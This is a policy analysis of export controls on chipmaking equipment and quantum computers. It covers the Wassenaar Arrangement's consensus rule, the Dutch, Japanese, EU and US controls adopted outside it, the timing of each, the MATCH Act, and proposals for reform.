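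Based on the House committee's percentages, the five toolmakers' worldwide revenue grew by about 6% between 2022 and 2024, from $92 billion to $97 billion. If Chinese purchases had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $24 billion in 2024 instead of $38 billion. The extra $14 billion, roughly, includes any purchases that companies brought forward, but also deliveries on old orders and equipment for new factories that the Chinese government would have subsidised anyway. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2015, long before the controls.

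If companies had only bought early, their purchases should have dropped later. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. China's share was 36% in 2024, but ASML's total sales have grown a great deal, reaching €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 because of demand for AI, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

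At that rate, 20% would be about €9.4 billion a year, compared with about €10.2 billion in 2024. Chinese purchases from ASML have therefore probably fallen only a little, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond. This suggests lasting growth more than a single rush to buy, although buyers who keep expecting new controls could also keep stockpiling.

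The choice of machines is better evidence that the rules changed what companies bought. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero. Buyers switched to the machine they could still get. Some probably also ordered extra machines before the Dutch licence requirement of September 2024, but the annual totals do not show how many. Separating these early orders from the rest would require order and delivery dates for each factory, which the companies do not publish.

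### What the machines produced

Huawei put a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor on sale on 29 August 2023, three days before the first Dutch order took effect. SMIC must have made that processor with machines it already had, so the machines that arrived during the delay could only add to its capacity. The House committee says SMIC's production with older immersion machines seems to be inefficient and yield a high share of faulty chips.

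Chinese companies still had only a low single-digit percentage of the world market for advanced processors in 2025, and the committee found that their capacity had grown little since the controls of 2020 and 2022. This finding is more credible because the committee wanted much wider bans and so had reason to stress the failures of existing ones. China's share of the market for older chips kept rising, which the controls allowed.

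Chinese toolmakers also raised their share of their home market from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, mostly outside lithography. Fouquet said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography companies had made no marked progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). ASML's finance chief said at about the same time that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development. Both statements could be true if Chinese factories have little reason to buy an inferior local machine while ASML can still supply them, but ASML also has a large business in China to protect.

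### Why three partners still took most of a year

In a March 2023 letter to parliament, the Dutch government said it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid unwanted strategic dependencies, and maintain Dutch technological leadership. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government named China or mentioned an agreement with the United States, probably to reduce the risk of retaliation. Japan's trade minister said he did "not have one particular country in mind". The Japanese government also said it was not aligning with the American measures, although the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune writes that the United States had asked both countries for similar restrictions.

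The fear of retaliation was reasonable. China's ambassador to the Netherlands told a Dutch newspaper that the decision would have consequences and that "China won't just swallow this".

Emily Benson of CSIS told The New York Times that both governments also feared foreign competitors would replace their companies in China and, over time, erode their technological lead (*Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*). DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, expected the rules to hurt Japanese suppliers more than American or Dutch ones because the Japanese suppliers had larger market shares in China. Japan's trade minister predicted a limited effect on earnings. Mayer Brown (2023) reported that ASML said in early 2023 it could not yet assess the consequences.

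These worries would have existed under any voting rule. A majority vote at Wassenaar would not have protected ASML from Chinese retaliation, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would still have had to write the controls into law. The consensus rule therefore cannot explain the first ten months or so of the delay. But the question was unusually difficult, because the three governments were deciding how to treat China as well as which machines to list. Partners might agree faster on a less contentious question.

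The lack of a Wassenaar entry made the Dutch decision legally more awkward. The Netherlands relied on a provision of EU law that lets a member state add its own controls for public security, and the resulting order applied only to exports from the Netherlands. In early 2023 CSIS had urged Germany, which makes key components for chipmaking machines, and South Korea to join. A Wassenaar listing would have committed both countries to the control. If there had been no objections, it could have reached German exporters about a year before the EU's own list did.

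## Controls agreed by some members without the rest

Russia's veto keeps an entry off the Wassenaar list, but other governments can still adopt the same text at home. Since 2023 many members have done so for quantum computers, chipmaking machines and other items. These small-group controls, which officials call "plurilateral", avoid the consensus rule, but each government must still decide to adopt them and write them into law.

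### From a blocked draft to national lists

The Arrangement's founding document lets members control items beyond the common list. If one government rejects a text that the Experts Group has worked out, the others can still put it into their own law, losing only the assurance that all 42 members will apply it.

The entries on quantum computers seem to come from a shared draft, since five governments are unlikely to have separately chosen a threshold as unusual as 34 qubits (the units in which a quantum computer holds information). Britain, Canada, France and Spain adopted entries starting at that number before the United States did. The American entry covers machines with 34 to 99 working qubits if their basic two-qubit operation fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Larger machines need a licence even if they make more errors, and those with 2,000 or more qubits need one whatever their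 error rate.

Under Article 9 of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use law, an EU government can act alone to ban the export of an unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for it, on grounds of public security or human rights, according to an order in Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2026). Governments notify the European Commission of these controls, and it publishes their lists. Under Article 10, any other EU government can then require a licence for an item on a published list without having a list of its own. But it must first tell the exporter that the goods may be meant for a use that raises those concerns, so it has to know about the sale in advance.

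Spain acted first, controlling quantum computers through the Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo's *Orden ICT/534/2023*, published on 31 May 2023. The Dutch list of chipmaking equipment followed in June. The Commission published both countries' controls on 20 October, according to the European Studies Unit's *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items*. Other EU governments therefore had to wait nearly five months before they could apply the Spanish entries under Article 10.

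### The American exception for matching controls

The United States added its own versions of these controls in September 2024 and used them to reward governments that had done the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) set up a "900 series" for items that partner governments control but that are not on the Wassenaar list. The rule covers quantum computers and their components, some chipmaking equipment, technology for gate-all-around chips, and 3D printing.

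An American company needs a licence to sell a quantum computer to a Japanese laboratory unless Japan has an equivalent control and BIS lists Japan for that item in a table on its website. Companies can also re-export the item among the approved countries without US permission.

BIS updates the table as governments pass their laws. It added Denmark, Finland and Japan for some items on 17 September, eleven days after the rule took effect (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). By the end of the year, CSIS counted eleven eligible countries and 24 controlled technologies, though an eligible country did not necessarily qualify for all 24.

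The penalty for an ally that does not match the American control is mild. BIS presumes it will approve license applications for most Wassenaar members, so their companies face paperwork and delay but can expect to get the goods. It presumes it will refuse applications for China and Russia, and judges most others case by case. Laboratories can keep sharing quantum software and technology with most Chinese employees if they report it every year.

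Because Wassenaar members had not agreed on the new entries, BIS controlled them on two legal grounds, national security and regional stability. It normally cites national security alone for weapons-related items that a multilateral group has agreed to control. BIS also said it would keep seeking a Wassenaar listing, as section 1758 requires.

### How the EU made the blocked entries common

National lists work badly in a single market. A company in Madrid could move a quantum computer without an export licence to an EU country whose national list did not cover it, then ship it out of the EU from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, called for one uniform list for this reason, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*.

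Article 17 of the regulation allows the Commission to change the common list only in line with commitments that EU governments have accepted as members of the export control groups. For years that meant decisions the groups had adopted. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission suggested that those commitments might also cover items that some members had supported and others had blocked, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*. EU ministers asked for further analysis that May.

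The governments solved this by declaring their commitment directly on 23 May 2025. The memorandum attached to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) says the Commission's powers cover commitments that governments made as Wassenaar members but that the Arrangement has "not yet" added to its list. The Commission sent the documents to the Council and the European Parliament on 5 June, consulted national experts on 12 June and adopted the regulation in September. The new entries, known as the "500 series", took effect on 15 November.

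This reading of Article 17 is open to dispute. The Arrangement has not asked anyone to accept a blocked entry, and Cyprus cannot have accepted one as a member because it does not belong to the Arrangement. But all the governments whose powers are at stake agreed, and neither the Council nor the Parliament objected within the two months allowed.

This meant the EU needed the consent of its own 27 governments rather than all 42 in Wassenaar. All 27 still had to agree, because the Commission justified the change on the grounds that every EU government had accepted the commitments. If one had refused, the national lists would have stayed as they were.

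### How long the detour took

The table covers quantum computers and the dry etching machines that carve patterns into chips. The national entries for etching machines may differ in detail. American exporters already needed licences to send such machines to China from November 2023.

| Step | Quantum computers | Months since first control | Dry etching machines | Months since first control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
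| First national control | Spain, 31 May 2023 | 0 | Japan, 23 July 2023 | 0 |
| US rule for all destinations | 6 September 2024 | 15 | 6 September 2024 | 13 |
| EU common list | 15 November 2025 | 29 | 15 November 2025 | 27 |

An ordinary Wassenaar listing takes 20 to 22 months from proposal to European law if nobody objects. For a fair comparison, the controls on quantum technologies should also be timed from when governments proposed them, which was well before Spain acted. The Wassenaar Secretariat was already discussing those proposals in October 2022, so on the usual calendar governments had submitted them by March 2022. Counting from that March, the EU took 44 months to put the controls into law, as long as a listing takes when members agree to it only in the third year.

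If the members had adopted a quantum entry in December 2023, after Spain had shown that the text was usable, it would have become EU law in November 2024 with the rest of that year's changes. EU-wide quantum controls therefore came about a year later than they could have.

Individual governments acted sooner. According to CSIS's dates, Spain introduced its control 29 months before the EU did, France 21 months before and Italy 16. Once the governments had agreed, the Commission took less than six months to get from their notice to the law, compared with 11 to 13 months for an ordinary Wassenaar update. Most of the delay since the white paper came earlier, in the 16 months the governments took to commit.

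The United States acted no faster on quantum computers, although Russia had no say in its decision. BIS first asked for comments on controlling quantum computing in November 2018 and published its rule almost six years later, having spent part of that time negotiating with partners.

The delay probably did little damage in the case of quantum computers. IBM's Heron processor, introduced in December 2023, has 133 qubits. A machine of that size needs a licence only if its error rate is one in a thousand or less, and Heron's was several in a thousand. The drafters had set a threshold that the industry had not yet reached, but they could not do the same for etching machines that Chinese factories were already using.

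### What the separate lists cost

Seven EU governments had adopted national lists by late 2025: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Hogan Lovells warns that these lists may differ in language, legal form and coverage. The American exception gave exporters more to check, since eleven countries and 24 technologies make 264 combinations.

Industry groups objected more to the differences between countries' controls than to the controls themselves. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 mechanical engineering companies, urged Wassenaar members to adopt the controls under discussion even if Russia vetoed them, according to CSIS. Two Swedish trade associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules.

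The common list of 2025 removed much of this inside the EU. But Spain, the Netherlands and Finland still had national lists in July 2026, as Lester reports, and Spain's still included quantum computers, though the Netherlands had amended its rules on 24 November 2025, effective from 15 November.

Small groups also leave out suppliers. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel did not take part in the Wassenaar talks, so they have no draft from those talks to adopt at home. South Korea is a Wassenaar member but was not among the eleven countries CSIS counted in 2024. A buyer can turn to any of these countries that makes a comparable product. This is a serious weakness for controls on quantum computers, where several countries have competing companies, but it matters less for advanced lithography, where a single Dutch company controls the supply.

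Adopting controls outside the Arrangement could make Russia more or less cooperative within it. Russia's veto has less effect when the other members adopt a control anyway, so Moscow might drop it in exchange for something it wants. It might also refuse to let the experts finish drafts that the others will later apply to Russia. The December 2025 plenary, held three weeks after the EU's new list took effect, announced no new controls and gave no sign of improved cooperation.

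The members that act separately still need the Arrangement. Its experts draft the texts, and the EU's legal argument holds only while governments can accept commitments as Wassenaar members. If those governments left, the Commission would need a new basis for its 500 series.

### China's and Russia's objections

China complains that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back a competitor, and forces other countries to help through "long-arm jurisdiction", the application of American law abroad. It brought a case against the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. When congressional leaders moved to add further restrictions to the annual defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the proposed restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

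China also argues, on behalf of developing countries, that closed groups of rich exporters should not decide who may buy civilian technology, and that the UN, where every state has a vote, should discuss the rules. In 2021 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which passed over the opposition of the United States and most of its allies.

That argument has some force against small-group controls. Members promised in 1996 that the Wassenaar Arrangement would not be directed against any state, and they could point to Russia's presence as evidence. A control that only the United States and its partners adopt is harder to present as neutral, especially when the American rule includes a presumption that licences for China will be refused. The European entries, however, apply to every destination outside the EU. China also weakens its own case by restricting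 exports of critical minerals and using export restrictions to pressure other governments.

Russia objects more to the procedure. Its officials defend consensus as a matter of equality between states, and it regards sanctions without UN Security Council approval as illegitimate. From this point of view, governments that negotiate a text under a consensus rule and then adopt it without consensus are breaking the terms of the negotiation.

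The founding document does not support that conclusion, because it makes Russia's consent necessary only for the common list.

### The MATCH Act

Under its 2024 exception, the United States offered allies easier trade if they matched its controls. CSIS warned that year that Washington might go back to applying its law abroad if they did not. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced on 2 April 2026, would do that for chipmaking equipment.

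The original text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | What American officials must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Start asking allied suppliers to adopt matching controls |
| 60 days | List the equipment and the Chinese and other factories concerned |
| 90 days | Tell Congress which allies have not acted |
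| 150 days | Certify that all allied suppliers have matching controls, or extend US controls to those that have not |
| 240 days | Latest date if officials use a single 90-day waiver |

The equipment includes every immersion lithography machine and, in general, any tool that China and the other countries of concern cannot make in large numbers at close to the market leader's quality. Allies would have to block sales of these tools to anyone in those countries. They would also have to end servicing of machines in advanced factories and in any plant linked to companies such as SMIC and Huawei. Existing factories that foreign companies own and run would be exempt.

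If an ally did not comply, BIS would apply the foreign direct product rule and similar powers much more widely than it does now. The bill would cover any foreign machine containing any amount of American content or a chip probably made with American technology, which includes almost all modern equipment. Officials could also restrict the use of essential components, which would seriously harm ASML because it makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego. BIS could lift the controls for an ally that later adopted its own, and the law would expire after five years.

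The deadlines are tight compared with 2023, when rule-making alone took Japan six months and the Netherlands seven. Even with the waiver, the two governments would have to agree within a month or two.

The MATCH Act's sponsors say that China uses front companies to get around restrictions on named buyers, and buys from companies in allied countries what American companies may not sell. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts argues that this "puts American companies last". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who endorsed the bill, accuses foreign suppliers of free-riding while the United States bears the cost.

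The argument about lost sales applies more to Tokyo Electron than to ASML, which has no American rival. The case for covering ASML is based on its older immersion machines and its servicing of machines that reached China before any controls applied.

### What the allies object to

The Dutch government says the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerdsma promised to do everything they could to stop the bill, and Sjoerdsma arranged to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

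Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Politico reporting cited in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage".

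Šefčovič and the sponsors seem to mean different things by "gap". European controls may well stop most illegal exports, but the sponsors object to sales and servicing that Dutch and Japanese law allows, so better enforcement would not settle the dispute.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, close to everything the company sells in China. JPMorgan's estimate is lower, a 10% cut in ASML's expected 2028 revenue, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026).

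The Netherlands and Japan both imposed controls on items outside Wassenaar in 2023, so CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* is wrong to say, as a general rule, that they cannot. But new laws could take longer than the bill's 150 days, particularly in Japan if it had to restrict its citizens' work abroad. The paper is more convincing on BIS, which has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements and has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments. Under the bill, the weakened agency would have to conclude difficult talks within the same 150 days.

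CSIS also expects China to retaliate and speed up its effort to replace foreign tools. Since December 2025 China has required chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, although Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. The effort is therefore already under way without the MATCH Act, and the bill can only add to it.

### Where the bill stands

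The MATCH Act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text agreed by negotiators from both chambers, which includes the act even though Senator Ruben Gallego had suggested it might slip to 2027. Congress was expected to pass the defence bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), which attributes the momentum partly to a hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China.

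The new version keeps the 150 days, the extension to allies' equipment and the exemption for existing foreign-owned factories, which should protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official who had endorsed the original, thinks the new equipment controls are weaker. As of 9 December, the House and Senate still had to vote on the bill and the president had to sign it. If he signs before the end of the month, the 150 days will run out around the end of May 2027.

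That would be about six months before the December 2027 plenary, the earliest at which members could normally adopt a proposal submitted in March 2027. The United States would have gained those six months by threatening its closest partners in the Arrangement.

### Proposals for reform

Most proposals try to speed up the international agreement, and some deal with the work that governments do at home.

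| Proposal | Stage it would shorten | Who would have to consent |
|---|---|---|
| New regime of technology-producing states | Agreement on a text | Every state that joins |
| Majority voting at Wassenaar | Agreement on a text | All 42 members, including Russia |
| Provisional listing at Wassenaar | Waiting for the plenary | All 42 members |
| Provisional listing in the EU | Agreement and transposition | EU governments and, for a new law, the European Parliament |
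| More US departments able to propose rules | Preparation in Washington | Congress and the president |

CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* proposed in 2022 that the United States build a coalition broader than Wassenaar, with chip producers such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel. The coalition would include the suppliers that matter most for AI hardware, and it would have no Russian veto and need no December deadline. But the founders would first have to agree on its purpose, and many European governments do not want a body aimed at China. Taiwan's membership would also be awkward because hardly any of the likely members recognise it as a state. CSIS later described a smaller version, modelled on the G7, with South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands.

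Pax Silica, an American-led group, already brings together several countries that supply chips and AI hardware. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Netherlands joined in June 2026 while still opposing the MATCH Act. Governments can evidently agree to work together on chips and still disagree about what to withhold from China.

Majority voting would end vetoes at the plenary, but Russia would have to agree to it. Even then, the experts would still need months to draft each entry, and the EU would need about a year to write it into law.

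Provisional listing would let governments apply a draft control before everyone has accepted it. Wassenaar members could give each entry an end date, as they already do with validity notes, so that it lapsed unless they confirmed it. But they would have to create the procedure by consensus, and Russia has no more reason to accept provisional controls on chips than permanent ones. The EU does not need Russia's consent. In May 2024 its ministers raised the idea of "temporarily introducing new items" to the common list, and the 500 series has since achieved much the same thing without an end date.

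An end date would be worth adding. The flawed entry on intrusion software stayed in EU law for four years, and a faster procedure would have put it there sooner. A 60-day public consultation and automatic expiry would add little time compared with the delays the reform removes.

The Interagency Coordination and Export Control Act, another bill of 2026, would let the U.S. State, Defense and Energy Departments propose export rules directly when the Commerce Department is slow. CSIS objects that senior officials could then decide on rules outside the normal process, which includes public comment. Public comment exposed the mistake in the intrusion software case.

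Transposition into EU law gets the least attention, although EU governments could shorten it without the consent of Russia or any other country outside the EU. The Commission needed less than six months for the 500 series once governments had agreed. If it worked as fast after each December plenary, new Wassenaar entries would enter EU law by June instead of November.
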